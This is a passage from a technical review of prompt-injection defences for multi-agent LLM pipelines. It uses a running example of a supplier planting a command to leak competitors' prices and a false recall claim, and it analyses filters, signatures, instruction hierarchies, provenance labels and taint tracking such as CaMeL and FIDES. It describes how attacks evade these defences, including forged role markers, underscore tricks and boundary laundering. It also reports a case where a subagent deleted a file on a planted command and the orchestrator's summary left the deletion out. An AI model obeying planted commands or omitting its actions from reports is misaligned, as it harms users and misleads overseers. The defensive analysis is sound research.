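False alarms accumulate in the same way. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) reports a 2.3% false-alarm rate for a message classifier in a workflow with 15 messages between agents. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a clean run is 1 − 0.977^15, or about 30%. To interrupt no more than 5% of clean runs, the classifier would have to wrongly flag at most about one message in 300.

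Most alarms will also be false if attacks are rare. Suppose one message in 1,000 is hostile and the filter catches 90% of those. For every 1,000 messages, it raises 0.9 correct alarms and 23 false ones on average, so fewer than 4% of alarms are real. An employee who has to review them may soon start approving every flagged message.

If one filter misses 10% of attacks, adding a second that independently misses 10% cuts the misses to 1%. But if each filter has a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, the pair would interrupt half of all clean 15-message runs. The gain in security also depends on the filters missing different attacks. A command that looks like ordinary data may get past both, and Nasr and colleagues still got attacks past several detectors combined.

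Repeated attacks aren't independent either. If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, an attacker gains nothing by resending it, so the formula overstates his chances. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, attacks on Gemini 4 Argon had succeeded in 13% of scenarios after 150 attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that would have risen to about 26% after 320 attempts, but it rose to 34%. With only 100 scenarios, the difference could be due to chance, though a higher figure is what we would expect if attackers learn from one another's attempts.

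The outcomes of attempts against different companies can also be correlated. If supplier C sends the same offer to 100 buyers who all use the same model and filter, it may succeed against nearly all of them or almost none. Practising on a different model helps an attacker less. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found that texts optimised on small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5.

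False alarms also tend to cluster. An offer for security software may mention passwords and urgent updates on every page, so one run may trigger several alarms while most trigger none. False alarms would then interrupt fewer than 30% of clean runs, but buyers of security software might find the pipeline unusable.

### False claims without suspicious wording

The claim that supplier B has recalled its product contains no command for a filter to find. A judge checking for injections would correctly let it through, and a rewriter would keep it because a recall matters to the purchase. A rewrite may also drop the words "according to supplier C", like the summaries in Hu's experiment.

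A filter can instead check whether a statement belongs in the place where it appears. *PIPES* (2026) describes a filter that divides a tool's response into units, compares each with prior expectations and with evidence of where it came from, and removes any that don't fit. For the supplier pipeline, a developer could specify that an offer may describe only the supplier's own goods. The filter would then remove the recall claim without determining whether it was true. But it would also remove a true warning about supplier B and let through a false delivery date for supplier C's own product. Someone also has to write suitable expectations for each kind of source.

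Checking claims against other evidence tests their truth more directly. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) added a layer to the message channel that breaks messages into claims, traces where each came from and checks them against evidence. The layer prevented a false claim from taking hold in the final result in at least 89% of runs.

Their model of how false claims spread helps to explain why the check should come before delivery. Let β be the chance that one agent's use of a claim leads another to adopt it in the next round, and δ the chance that an agent which has adopted the claim drops it. A matrix A records which agents read which others, and ρ(A), its largest eigenvalue, measures how strongly those connections amplify a claim. A false claim initially spreads if

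β × ρ(A) > δ

For systems with a central agent, Xie and colleagues' best fit was β = 0.67 and δ = 0, so agents almost never dropped a false claim unaided. If an orchestrator exchanges messages with five subagents, ρ(A) is √5, or about 2.2, and with the same β, βρ(A) is about 1.5. Since δ is a probability and can't exceed 1, correcting agents after they have adopted the claim can't prevent the initial spread on its own. Even if half of them dropped it each round, β would have to fall below about 0.22, which means preventing two-thirds of adoptions. This is only a rough guide, because β may differ in a group of another size.

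Checking many claims takes a lot of time and compute. Three offers with twenty factual claims each would need sixty checks, and some claims, such as supplier C's claim about its own production capacity, may have no independent source. Searching the web also brings in new text, which may contain commands or repeat supplier C's own press release.

A search that finds nothing doesn't settle whether a claim is true either. An official register might not yet list a recall announced yesterday. If the checker deletes every unconfirmed claim, the buyer may miss a real safety problem. If it instead labels such claims "unconfirmed" and passes them on, the analyst and the mailer have to keep that label when they write their own messages.

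## Does telling agents where a message came from help?

A developer can filter messages between agents, or deliver each one with a record of its origin and let the receiving agent judge how far to rely on it. If the analyst knows that the claim about supplier B's recall comes from supplier C, it can discount the claim. If the mailer knows that an order to send out prices began as a sentence in an offer, it can ignore the order.

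Developers call a record of where a message came from "provenance", but they use the word for a name written into the text, a cryptographic signature, or a history of the sources behind a claim, which prove very different things.

### A name, a signature and a history of sources

The harness can accurately label the reader's report "[Reader]:" because it tracks which agent produced it. But the analyst's model receives that label as more text, and supplier C can type "[Orchestrator]:" into its offer. A label is therefore weak evidence of a message's source unless ordinary code strips out imitations before the model reads the message.

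To sign a message, the sender's software combines it with a secret key to produce a short code. The recipient's software uses the matching public key to check the code against the message, and the check fails if even one character has changed. A valid signature proves that whoever holds the sender's key signed exactly this message, but the message may still be false, or someone may have manipulated the sender while it was writing.

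A history of sources might record that the recall claim comes from page 4 of supplier C's offer and that nothing else confirms it. The analyst needs this information, but its reliability depends on how it was recorded. The harness can reliably log which documents the reader received, but that log covers the whole offer rather than a single sentence. The reader can write a more precise history itself, but it could make mistakes or be influenced by a planted sentence.

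Even a complete log may not show whether a message gave an agent good reason to act. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes a source's influence on an output from the support it gives that output. A false item in an agent's memory, for example, can cause an action without supporting it. Similarly, a log could show that the analyst read supplier C's offer before marking supplier B down, but not that the offer gave it a good reason to do so. Wang and colleagues also found that few of the works they reviewed report protecting their records against tampering.

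### Names written into the text

Lee and Tiwari tested whether they could stop their self-replicating text by putting each agent's name in front of its replies, so that the next agent could tell a colleague's message from the user's request. The labels reduced the attack success rate by only 5%. They point out that ordinary prompt injections also work on a model that knows it is reading an email. Their planted text also imitated a new message from the user, so the next agent received both a true label and a forged one.

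They had more success with marking, which inserts a special symbol such as a caret to set agents' text apart from the user's. Marking stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded after the researchers put underscores between the words of the planted text. When they combined marking with name tags, no attacks succeeded. Name tags also worked well with a standing instruction never to modify the user's request, and only 3% of attacks succeeded. With a "sandwich", which repeats the user's request around each agent's reply, 16% succeeded, compared with nearly all attacks when the sandwich was used alone.

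These results come from attacks that the researchers wrote by hand for OpenAI's 2024 GPT models. Marking alone also scored 0% until they made one adjustment to the attack, and they describe no adjustment aimed at the combination. Lee and Tiwari caution that automatically generated text can get past such defences, as Nasr and colleagues later demonstrated for many filters. The 0% therefore shows that names can strengthen another defence against a known attack, but it is little evidence of how the combination would perform against an attacker who has studied both defences.

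### Training models to rank their sources

Naming a message's sender may have little effect because nobody has taught the model how to use that information. Developers therefore train models to follow an instruction hierarchy. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) defines this as a ranking that determines which instruction prevails when sources of different priority conflict. Wallace and colleagues proposed the idea in 2024 with three levels. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) notes that the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, describes such a chain of command.

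OpenAI now ranks messages from the system first, then those from the developer, the user and tools. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the ranking as a procedure. It starts with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and works down from the highest role. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that the i-th role's instructions allow, then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

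Each instruction narrows the model's options unless it contradicts what the higher roles have already required, in which case the model ignores it.

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks that a short program can grade. In one task, a high-ranking message prohibits the model from revealing a PIN. An attacking model then writes a lower-ranking message to make it reveal the PIN, tests the message and revises it. The trained model earns a reward for obeying the higher-ranking message. The researchers also included harmless requests that look forbidden, so that the model couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

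GPT-5-Mini obeyed the higher-ranking message in 63.8% of tests by human attackers who adapted to it before this training, and in 88.2% afterwards. Its average over 16 tests of different kinds rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The drawbacks were small. Its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model in comparisons of chat answers fell from 71% to 66%, and its accuracy in resolving conflicts between the system and the developer stayed at 86%.

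Human attackers still get through in about 12% of tests, and they can try again when they fail. The ranking also fits a pipeline poorly because it has no separate rank for other agents. If the reader's report arrives with the low rank of a tool result, the analyst can use the prices in it and ignore any commands. But the orchestrator's assignment to the mailer needs a higher rank, or the mailer would have no reason to carry it out. If the orchestrator turns a planted demand into an assignment, the demand gets that higher rank too.

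*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises existing methods for relying on a few role labels that developers fix during training. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training with a five-level hierarchy. More levels would let a developer rank the reader below the orchestrator, but they wouldn't show the mailer where the orchestrator got its idea.

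Training can also make forgery more useful to attackers. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), models learn to trust text in the system and user roles more than text from tools. It also describes an attack called ChatInject, which exploits this trust by forging role markers inside a tool's output. Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can outweigh its real tag, so a forgery might not need the right markers.

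The procedure also removes an instruction only if it conflicts with a higher-ranking one. Supplier C's planted command to send the prices to another address doesn't contradict the user's request for an email to her manager, since the mailer can send both emails, so the rule, taken literally, would let the mailer obey. The developer has to anticipate the problem and add a higher-ranking instruction, such as a ban on emailing anyone but the manager. Ranking instructions doesn't affect the false recall claim.

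### Signed messages and honest senders

Paul and Nandy report the most impressive figures for signatures. They built a pipeline of six agents that analyses financial documents and tested it against 14 types of attack, with 50 planted texts for each. They ran the agents on three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest success rate among the three. They then tested four defences, separately and together: signing messages with a record of the agent, the task and any earlier contributors; sanitising at each agent's boundary; limiting tool access by role; and monitoring for unusual patterns of communication. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

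| Defence | Through user input | Through tool results | Through messages between agents | Through the orchestrator's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signing and origin record | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitising | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Limited tool access | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Pattern monitor | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

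The fall from 31% to 2.8% is hard to reconcile with what a signature does. In Paul and Nandy's threat model, the attacker controls some of the content that agents read but doesn't control the agents. Suppose the reader repeats supplier C's request to "validate" the quotation by sending out the competing prices. The reader's software signs this message like any other, and the orchestrator's software correctly accepts the signature, because the reader did write the message. The planted request then reaches the orchestrator with proof that it came from a trusted agent.

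Paul and Nandy argue that signing works because an attacker who injects instructions can't forge a valid signature. But when an honest agent repeats an injected instruction, the message carries that agent's valid signature. The record of earlier contributors might expose the instruction if the recipient had a rule for rejecting messages with a suspicious history, but the only rule the researchers describe is to quarantine unsigned messages. One possible explanation for the 2.8% is that their test messages entered the channel without a sender's key. Signing would stop such messages, but they would come from a different kind of attacker than one whose instructions are repeated by an honest agent.

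The arithmetic raises another doubt. The researchers tested four types of attack between agents and credit signing with preventing three of them. The fourth floods the recipient with text until it can no longer see its instructions, and it succeeded 28% of the time without signing. If signing stopped the other three completely but had no effect on the fourth, the average success rate across all four would be 7%, well above 2.8%.

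The overall result for all four defences together has a similar problem. Paul and Nandy report that the attack success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%, but the rates in the bottom row average about 3.2%, whether or not they are weighted by the number of attack types. The reported figure therefore understates the defences' effect, which doesn't change the conclusion much. A more important limitation is that the set of planted texts was fixed. The researchers had refined these texts against the agents' standing instructions but not against the new defences, and they acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might do better.

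Signing is still worthwhile wherever an outsider could insert or alter messages, for example when agents from two companies communicate over a network. It also lets an investigator identify which agent passed on a message. In this test, signing took only 3 milliseconds per message.

### When a label earns too much trust

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how agents use labels. Its benchmark, TrustFork, gives an orchestrator four subagents, one of which has a hidden risky goal. The orchestrator can't change any files, so it has to choose which subagents to consult and which to let act. It sees a short description of each subagent. Depending on the task, the description hides the subagent's identity or gives its model, its tier (frontier or efficient) or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's model family. In some tasks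 this information is false.

The researchers built 1,890 tasks from 30 scenarios, such as a cleaning tool that deletes too much or a web page with a planted command. They collected 27,826 valid runs from 16 systems, each pairing one of eight orchestrator models with one of three harnesses. The models included GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi K3. Another language model scored the runs.

When some of the evidence contradicted the risky subagent's response, the orchestrator still acted on that response in 72.0% of cases on average across the 16 systems, with a range of 48% to 100%. But with the OpenCode harness, when the orchestrator could choose how many subagents to consult, it had no warning in 73.2% of tasks because no evidence contradicted any response.

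Family labels had a large effect on whom the orchestrator consulted. With true labels, it obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks. With the labels reversed, so that its own family appeared foreign and vice versa, it did so in 74.6%. The difference shrank in later steps, and the risky response determined what the system did in 18.1% of tasks with true labels and 25.3% with reversed ones.

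Mao and colleagues attribute these changes to the labels alone, but part of the increase may come from the subagent models. Each combination of label, hidden goal and consultation rule used one fixed set of these models. In their example of a family label, the true version has subagents from several families, while the false version has four copies of one model.

The researchers tested three defences with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3. The first replaced each subagent's description with a neutral letter and removed model names from its replies. The second, attestation, used software to confirm which model each subagent was running and tell the orchestrator. The third forced a fresh check of the evidence before each change to the workspace. For each harness, the table gives a score from 0 to 100 for the harm remaining at the end of a run. The last column counts improvements across all eight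 measures of vulnerability in the three harnesses.

| Defence | Harm, OpenCode | Harm, OpenClaw | Harm, Pi | Measures improved (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 | – |
| Identity hidden | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 | 20 |
| Identity attested | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 | 11 |
| Check before acting | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 | 14 |

Hiding identity was the most consistent defence. For example, it made orchestrators better at recognising the security risk in all three harnesses. But the final harm rose slightly in two of them, so better decisions along the way did not reliably produce a safer result. A model assigned these scores, so differences of a point or less probably mean little. Tasks also took longer with identity hidden, and the average OpenCode task went from 153 to 270 seconds.

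The result for attestation is more surprising, because final harm rose in all three harnesses, though barely in OpenClaw, even though the attested labels were true. Mao and colleagues attribute this to attestation making the label more credible without making the subagent any safer. Proof that a subagent runs on a reputable model doesn't show what someone has put in its input, just as the reader's signature doesn't show whether it was tricked into writing the message.

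An accurate label can therefore still mislead a recipient who uses it to judge something the label doesn't cover. The orchestrator also sees the label before any evidence, so the label influences which evidence it gets. Soffer and colleagues' models similarly gave more weight to peers from their own group, even when the groups had meaningless names.

Hiding the labels can't help when several subagents read the same poisoned text. In one TrustFork run with hidden identities, a web page about Python contained a planted command to delete a file. The subagent that fetched the page deleted the file. A second subagent, which was supposed to verify the work, opened the same page and followed the same command. The orchestrator then gave the user a summary of the page without mentioning the deletion.

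TrustFork tested labels for the model behind a subagent, which concern the model's reputation. A phrase like "according to supplier C" gives the source of a particular claim, which bears directly on whether to believe it. In the supplier pipeline, a developer could hide which model the reader runs on while keeping supplier C's name attached to the recall claim.

### How a summary loses the source

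It is hard to keep the supplier's name attached once agents start to summarise. Hu found that rewriting often removes a caveat. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) examines a related problem, where a summary omits the fact that several reports go back to a single weak source. In one of its invented examples, every page gives 1204 as the year a town was founded, but the citations all lead back to an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing.

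The researchers gave twelve models 100 such cases, with five pages each. Seven models presented the claim as established in 29 to 96 cases. GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models did so in at most five cases, while accepting most claims that had independent primary sources. But two of the Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, were mainly reacting to openly doubtful wording in the original source. When all the pages had the same neutral wording and only the citations differed, Haiku accepted 68 of 100 claims with one origin and 75 of 100 with two, while GPT-5.5 accepted 4 with one origin and 93 with two.

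Supplier C could exploit this weakness by repeating the recall claim in a press release and getting a trade blog to copy it. A model that counts mentions would then treat the claim as having three sources.

Jiao and colleagues then split the work into a two-step pipeline. The first step read the pages and wrote a summary, and the second answered the question from that summary without seeing the pages. In some runs, the summary came with a label stating whether the claim had independent support. The table shows how many of the 100 weak claims each model labeled correctly when asked, and how many it then presented as established.

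| Answering model | Correct labels | Established, from its own summary | Established, with its own label added | Established, with a summary and label from Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o recognised 97 of the 100 weak claims when asked directly, but its summaries lost so much of that judgement that 76 answers presented the claim as fact. Adding GPT-4o's own label to the summary reduced this to 3. With Claude Opus's labels, all four models rejected every weak claim and accepted all 96 well-supported claims, so the labels didn't simply make them more cautious.

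The label helped because it passed on a decision that the next agent couldn't rewrite. A fixed English sentence worked as well as a field in a structured record. When the first step instead had to explain the claim's basis in its own words, the answering models still rejected all the weak claims, but they accepted only 344 of 384 well-supported ones because the free wording added unnecessary doubts.

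However, the answering models followed wrong labels as closely as correct ones. When a weaker model did the labelling, it marked 41 weak claims as independently supported, and the answering models presented these as established in 159 of 164 cases. An attacker would therefore target the agent that assigns the labels, which Jiao and colleagues did not test. They also gave every page visible citations, but real copies of a press release may not link to it. And they passed on one claim at a time, while a supplier's offer contains dozens.

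Labels also have to reach later agents intact. The agents in Cao and Dou's experiment had to reproduce the record of source and support attached to each claim. The record kept claims nearly as stable in the chain of five different models as in the same-model chains, but the fourth agent, Mistral 7B, reproduced it in full only 64.6% of the time. The fifth agent scored 99.9% for copying the record it received, but that record may already have been incomplete. Ordinary code could pass the record along without relying on the models to copy it, which would avoid this loss.

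### Finding out afterwards who wrote what

An investigator may have only the final text, without the labels. This could happen if the manager pastes the recommendation into a report and the pipeline's logs are unavailable. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to recover which agent wrote each part, but it has to be in place before the text is generated.

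Each agent has a secret key that makes it slightly more likely to choose certain tokens in a given context. A reader wouldn't notice the pattern, but an auditor with all the keys can measure it. For each agent a and position t, the auditor computes

f(t, a) = (1/w) × Σ xⱼ(a), summed over the w tokens that start at t

where xⱼ(a) measures how well token j fits agent a's pattern. The agent with the highest score probably wrote that stretch of text, and a marked change in its lead suggests a boundary between two authors.

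In groups of four to six agents, this method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. The best method without hidden patterns got 73% to 77% right. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 got less than 33% right when given only the text and the number of agents. The patterns did not measurably reduce the agents' accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

Knowing who wrote a passage isn't enough to tell who caused a failure. Nian and colleagues also tested existing methods for finding the agent responsible for a failed task. These methods identified the right agent in 0% to 4% of cases when the agents' names were removed from the transcript, about 21% to 24% when the recovered names were added, and at most 54% when the transcript was complete.

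The method assumes that agents cooperate, and the researchers did not test it against anyone trying to erase or forge the patterns. Heavy rewriting also weakens the patterns, which is a serious problem for the supplier pipeline. The mailer writes the final email in its own words and with its own pattern, so the audit would probably attribute the whole text to the mailer. Even if a sentence of the reader's report survived unchanged, the audit could trace it only to the reader, because supplier C has no key. An investigator looking for the source of the recall claim would do better to search the original offers, if someone had kept them.

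## Can rules outside the models limit what a manipulated message can do?

Names, rankings and source histories help only if the receiving model uses them well. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, assume that it sometimes won't. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Ordinary code has to enforce this, because it applies the same rule whatever the text contains. Supplier C's command may still steer the reader, the analyst or even the mailer, but the code only has to keep the prices of suppliers A and B from leaving the company as a result.

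### Limiting each agent's tools

The simplest rule is to give each agent only the tools it needs, so the reader agent gets no email tool. The limit also has to hold when one agent assigns work to another. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), a central service signs a delegation only if the delegating agent already holds every permission it is passing on. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a similar narrowing of permissions at each handover.

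Such limits are easy to add and worth having, but they would have done little to stop the notification agent in Naik and colleagues' attack, because it sent the stolen numbers with a tool it was supposed to have. The agent has to be able to send email, and an email to an attacker is the same kind of action as an email to the manager. To tell them apart, the code needs information about how the request came about.

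### Fixing the plan before anyone reads the offers

One way to limit what a manipulated message can do is to choose the actions before any untrusted text arrives. In the "plan-then-execute" pattern that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, a model turns the user's request into a list of tool calls, and the system then permits only those calls. In their example, a user asks to send today's schedule to their boss, so the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. A command hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third step, but it can change what the email says.

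The list can also be a short computer program with conditions in it. For the supplier comparison, it might look like this:

```
report = quarantined_model("Extract prices and terms", offers)
advice = quarantined_model("Compare the offers and pick one", report)
send_email(to=manager, body=advice)
```

The "quarantined model" in this program comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools but never reads outside text, while the quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. A controller written in ordinary code sits between them, carries out the actions, and stores results in variables such as "report" and "advice".

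The privileged model can't read the contents of these variables. It can pass "advice" to the email tool by name, and the controller inserts the text only when it sends the email. Supplier C's command enters the system with the offers, and the quarantined model may well follow it, but that model can't send anything, and the privileged model, which can send email, never receives the command. Willison allows the privileged model to read a quarantined result only when code can check it, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

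Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because one programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection.

The design also has a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out two years later in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025) recounts their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so a command planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The plan then runs as written but sends the document to the attacker.

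### Taint labels and the blocked email

Debenedetti and colleagues' system, CaMeL, closes this gap by tracking the data as well as the plan. Its privileged model writes a program in a restricted form of Python, and a custom interpreter runs it. The interpreter gives every value tags, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as a record of where the value came from and who may read it. Bob's supposed address came from the notes, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted and can refuse to send the email or ask the user first.

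These tags are taint labels, which ordinary code carries forward and checks before an action. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out the rules for combining them. If a value z derives from x and y, then

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

where ⊔ gives the more restrictive result. With T for trusted and U for untrusted, T ⊔ U = U, so an output is only as trusted as its least trusted input. A second label lists who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both.

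*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses these labels in two policies. The first allows an action if the decision to take it was made in a trusted context and any arguments that matter, such as a recipient, are also trusted. The second allows a message to be sent if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. A tool that sends data must satisfy at least one of the two.

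Suppose the supplier pipeline uses labels but no sealed variables, so the agents read one another's reports directly. The user's request is trusted. The harness labels supplier C's offer untrusted when the reader opens it, and from then on everything the reader writes is untrusted, including the command to email out the competing prices. The analyst combines the reader's report with a trusted assignment, but its output is still untrusted. The order the orchestrator gives the mailer after reading the analyst's report is untrusted too. The label remains even if paraphrasing has removed every trace of the attacker's wording.

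The mailer then tries to send the prices to the outside address. The first policy blocks this because the decision arose in an untrusted context. Under the second policy, the code checks who may read the prices. If the user, the manager and supplier A may read A's prices, and the user, the manager and supplier B may read B's, only the user and the manager may read the combination. The outside address isn't on that list, so the code blocks the email. The second policy allows the legitimate email to the manager.

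### The price of one untrusted page

Suppose the user also wants the pipeline to place the order. The choice of supplier depends on the offers, so the order fails the first policy, and the second doesn't apply to purchases. The code therefore blocks the order whether it is honest or fraudulent.

The labels are this coarse because nobody can reliably tell which part of a model's input produced a given part of its output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that, for now, an output has to take the labels of all its inputs. *Kairos* (2026) applies this rule to files as well. Any file an agent writes inherits the labels of everything the agent read beforehand, so text can't lose its label by passing through a shared folder. That would close the route through shared files in OpenAI's system, but it would also spread the labels to every agent that opens the folder.

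Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Their system, FIDES, limits the damage by putting data in a sealed variable only when reading it would lower the trust level of the planning model's context. The table gives the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75% | 70% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
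| Ordinary agent, labels checked | 37% | 73% | 37.5% | 20% |
| FIDES, labels checked | 59% | 41% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Label checks alone cut the ordinary agent's average from 84% to 42%. FIDES raised the average to 50%, and scored higher still with OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length. Travel was the exception. The checks did not lower the ordinary agent's score there, because many travel tasks use tools that may run in an untrusted context as long as nothing confidential leaks. FIDES completed fewer travel tasks because GPT-4o struggled to use the variables.

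A developer can also recover some usefulness by ordering the work carefully. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) restricts a subagent's tools only after it has read untrusted data. Under this rule, the reader could look up past deliveries in the company's own database before opening supplier C's offer.

### What the three systems guarantee

Without label checks, 152 planted commands succeeded against Costa and colleagues' ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, the researchers count no successes against either. AgentDojo's scoring still recorded three against FIDES, which the researchers discounted after inspecting them. The cases they discounted across all their systems included actions that the policy allowed and attacks that changed only the text an agent produced. Their count of zero therefore covers only forbidden actions, which FIDES is designed to prevent. Its formal guarantee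 also covers only direct flows of data, so an outsider who can see which tools an agent calls might still infer something about the secrets it has read.

CaMeL's results depend on who ran it and how. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw. SecureClaw's developers had little reason to tune a competitor's software, but Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, also found that CaMeL completed half as many banking tasks once its policy checks were on. Kolluri and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the one behind FIDES, put the performance loss for CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30%.

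Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's tracking can miss a leak. Suppose a program sets a flag to "rich" and changes it only if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that changes the flag never runs, so CaMeL doesn't label the flag as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. The researchers built a small programming language in which every value carries a label, and proved by computer that the labels hold even for agents that write and run their own code. An agent written in this language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, so an agent with a sound guarantee needn't complete fewer tasks than one with an unsound guarantee.

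*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a system that relies more on the user. It divides the work between a trusted agent with full access and an untrusted agent with minimal access. The trusted agent receives untrusted data only as identifiers such as "#DATA0". If it tries to use such data in a sensitive action, the system shows the user the data and its source and asks for approval.

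No attacks succeeded against the system on a modified AgentDojo. But Kim and colleagues counted an attack as stopped whenever the system raised an alert, because the user might refuse. A user who approves everything would get much less protection than this result implies. The system completed 62% of tasks. An ordinary agent completed 81%, but only 12% without falling to an attack. The system asked for approval about 1.5 times per task, compared with 4.1 for an agent that asked before every tool call. It also used 91% more tokens.

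Of 108 tasks that the ordinary agent completed and Prompt Flow Integrity did not, 76% failed because the trusted agent mishandled the untrusted data, most often by using an identifier incorrectly. These failures came from the models rather than the rules, and newer models should make fewer such mistakes.

### When every agent is secure but the pipeline isn't

CaMeL protects a single agent from what its tools return, but in a pipeline, one agent's data can become the next agent's instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each running its own copy of CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers had planted a command in the database to email the data to an outside address.

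The database agent and the orchestrator followed their plans exactly, because their planning models never received the command. But the orchestrator's program put the summary, which contained the command, into a request for the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent treats whatever the orchestrator sends as its user's request, so its planning model treated the planted command as a trusted instruction and wrote a program that also sent the email. The researchers call this boundary laundering.

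They also prove that the weakness is general. In any hierarchy with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will lead one agent to put that data into another's instructions, provided the agents can chain tool calls in the usual ways. Securing each agent separately therefore can't secure every such pipeline, but it does stop attacks that depend on changing one agent's own plan. In Naik and colleagues' set-up, where the attack had to trick the database agent into making an extra query, separate copies of CaMeL blocked all five attempts.

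The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each assignment into an instruction and a set of sealed variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on something a tool returned. For example, the orchestrator could tell the mailer to send the attached text to the manager, and put the analyst's recommendation in a variable that the mailer's planning model can't read. Labels stay attached to the variables, so later agents can check them too.

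Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several subagents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate copy of CaMeL for each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without a defence, which the researchers attribute partly to the benchmark's fixed attacks. An attacker who knows about the boundary can aim for it, so the Julie case is better evidence for multi-CaMeL than the difference between 0.2% and 0%.

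On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, individual copies of CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 points and less than one point. Multi-CaMeL works only where each agent has a single superior and all messages pass between an agent and its superior. It doesn't yet cover agents that talk as equals or share a memory, and it inherits the tracking gap that Garby and colleagues found.

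Other recent designs try to cover those channels. *DelegateGuard* (2026) treats a message to another agent, or a note in shared memory, as a transfer that the code has to check. The software that fetches the data labels it, and an agent can't remove a label by declaring the data safe. In *SafeFlow* (2026), labels follow messages from agent to agent, and a blocked action goes ahead only if a rule establishes that the task needs it and that the recipient is authorised.

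Permissions carry over between companies better than judgements about intent do. According to *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), existing protocols can trace each delegation back to the person who authorised it, even across company boundaries. But a score for how well a request still matches that person's intention doesn't carry over, because the receiving company works under different norms. If the recipient trusts the score naively, it is worse than no score. The same difference appears within a single system, *SentinelAgent*, which compares permissions exactly but checks intent with a classifier that caught 1.7% of malicious delegations before extra training and 88% after it.

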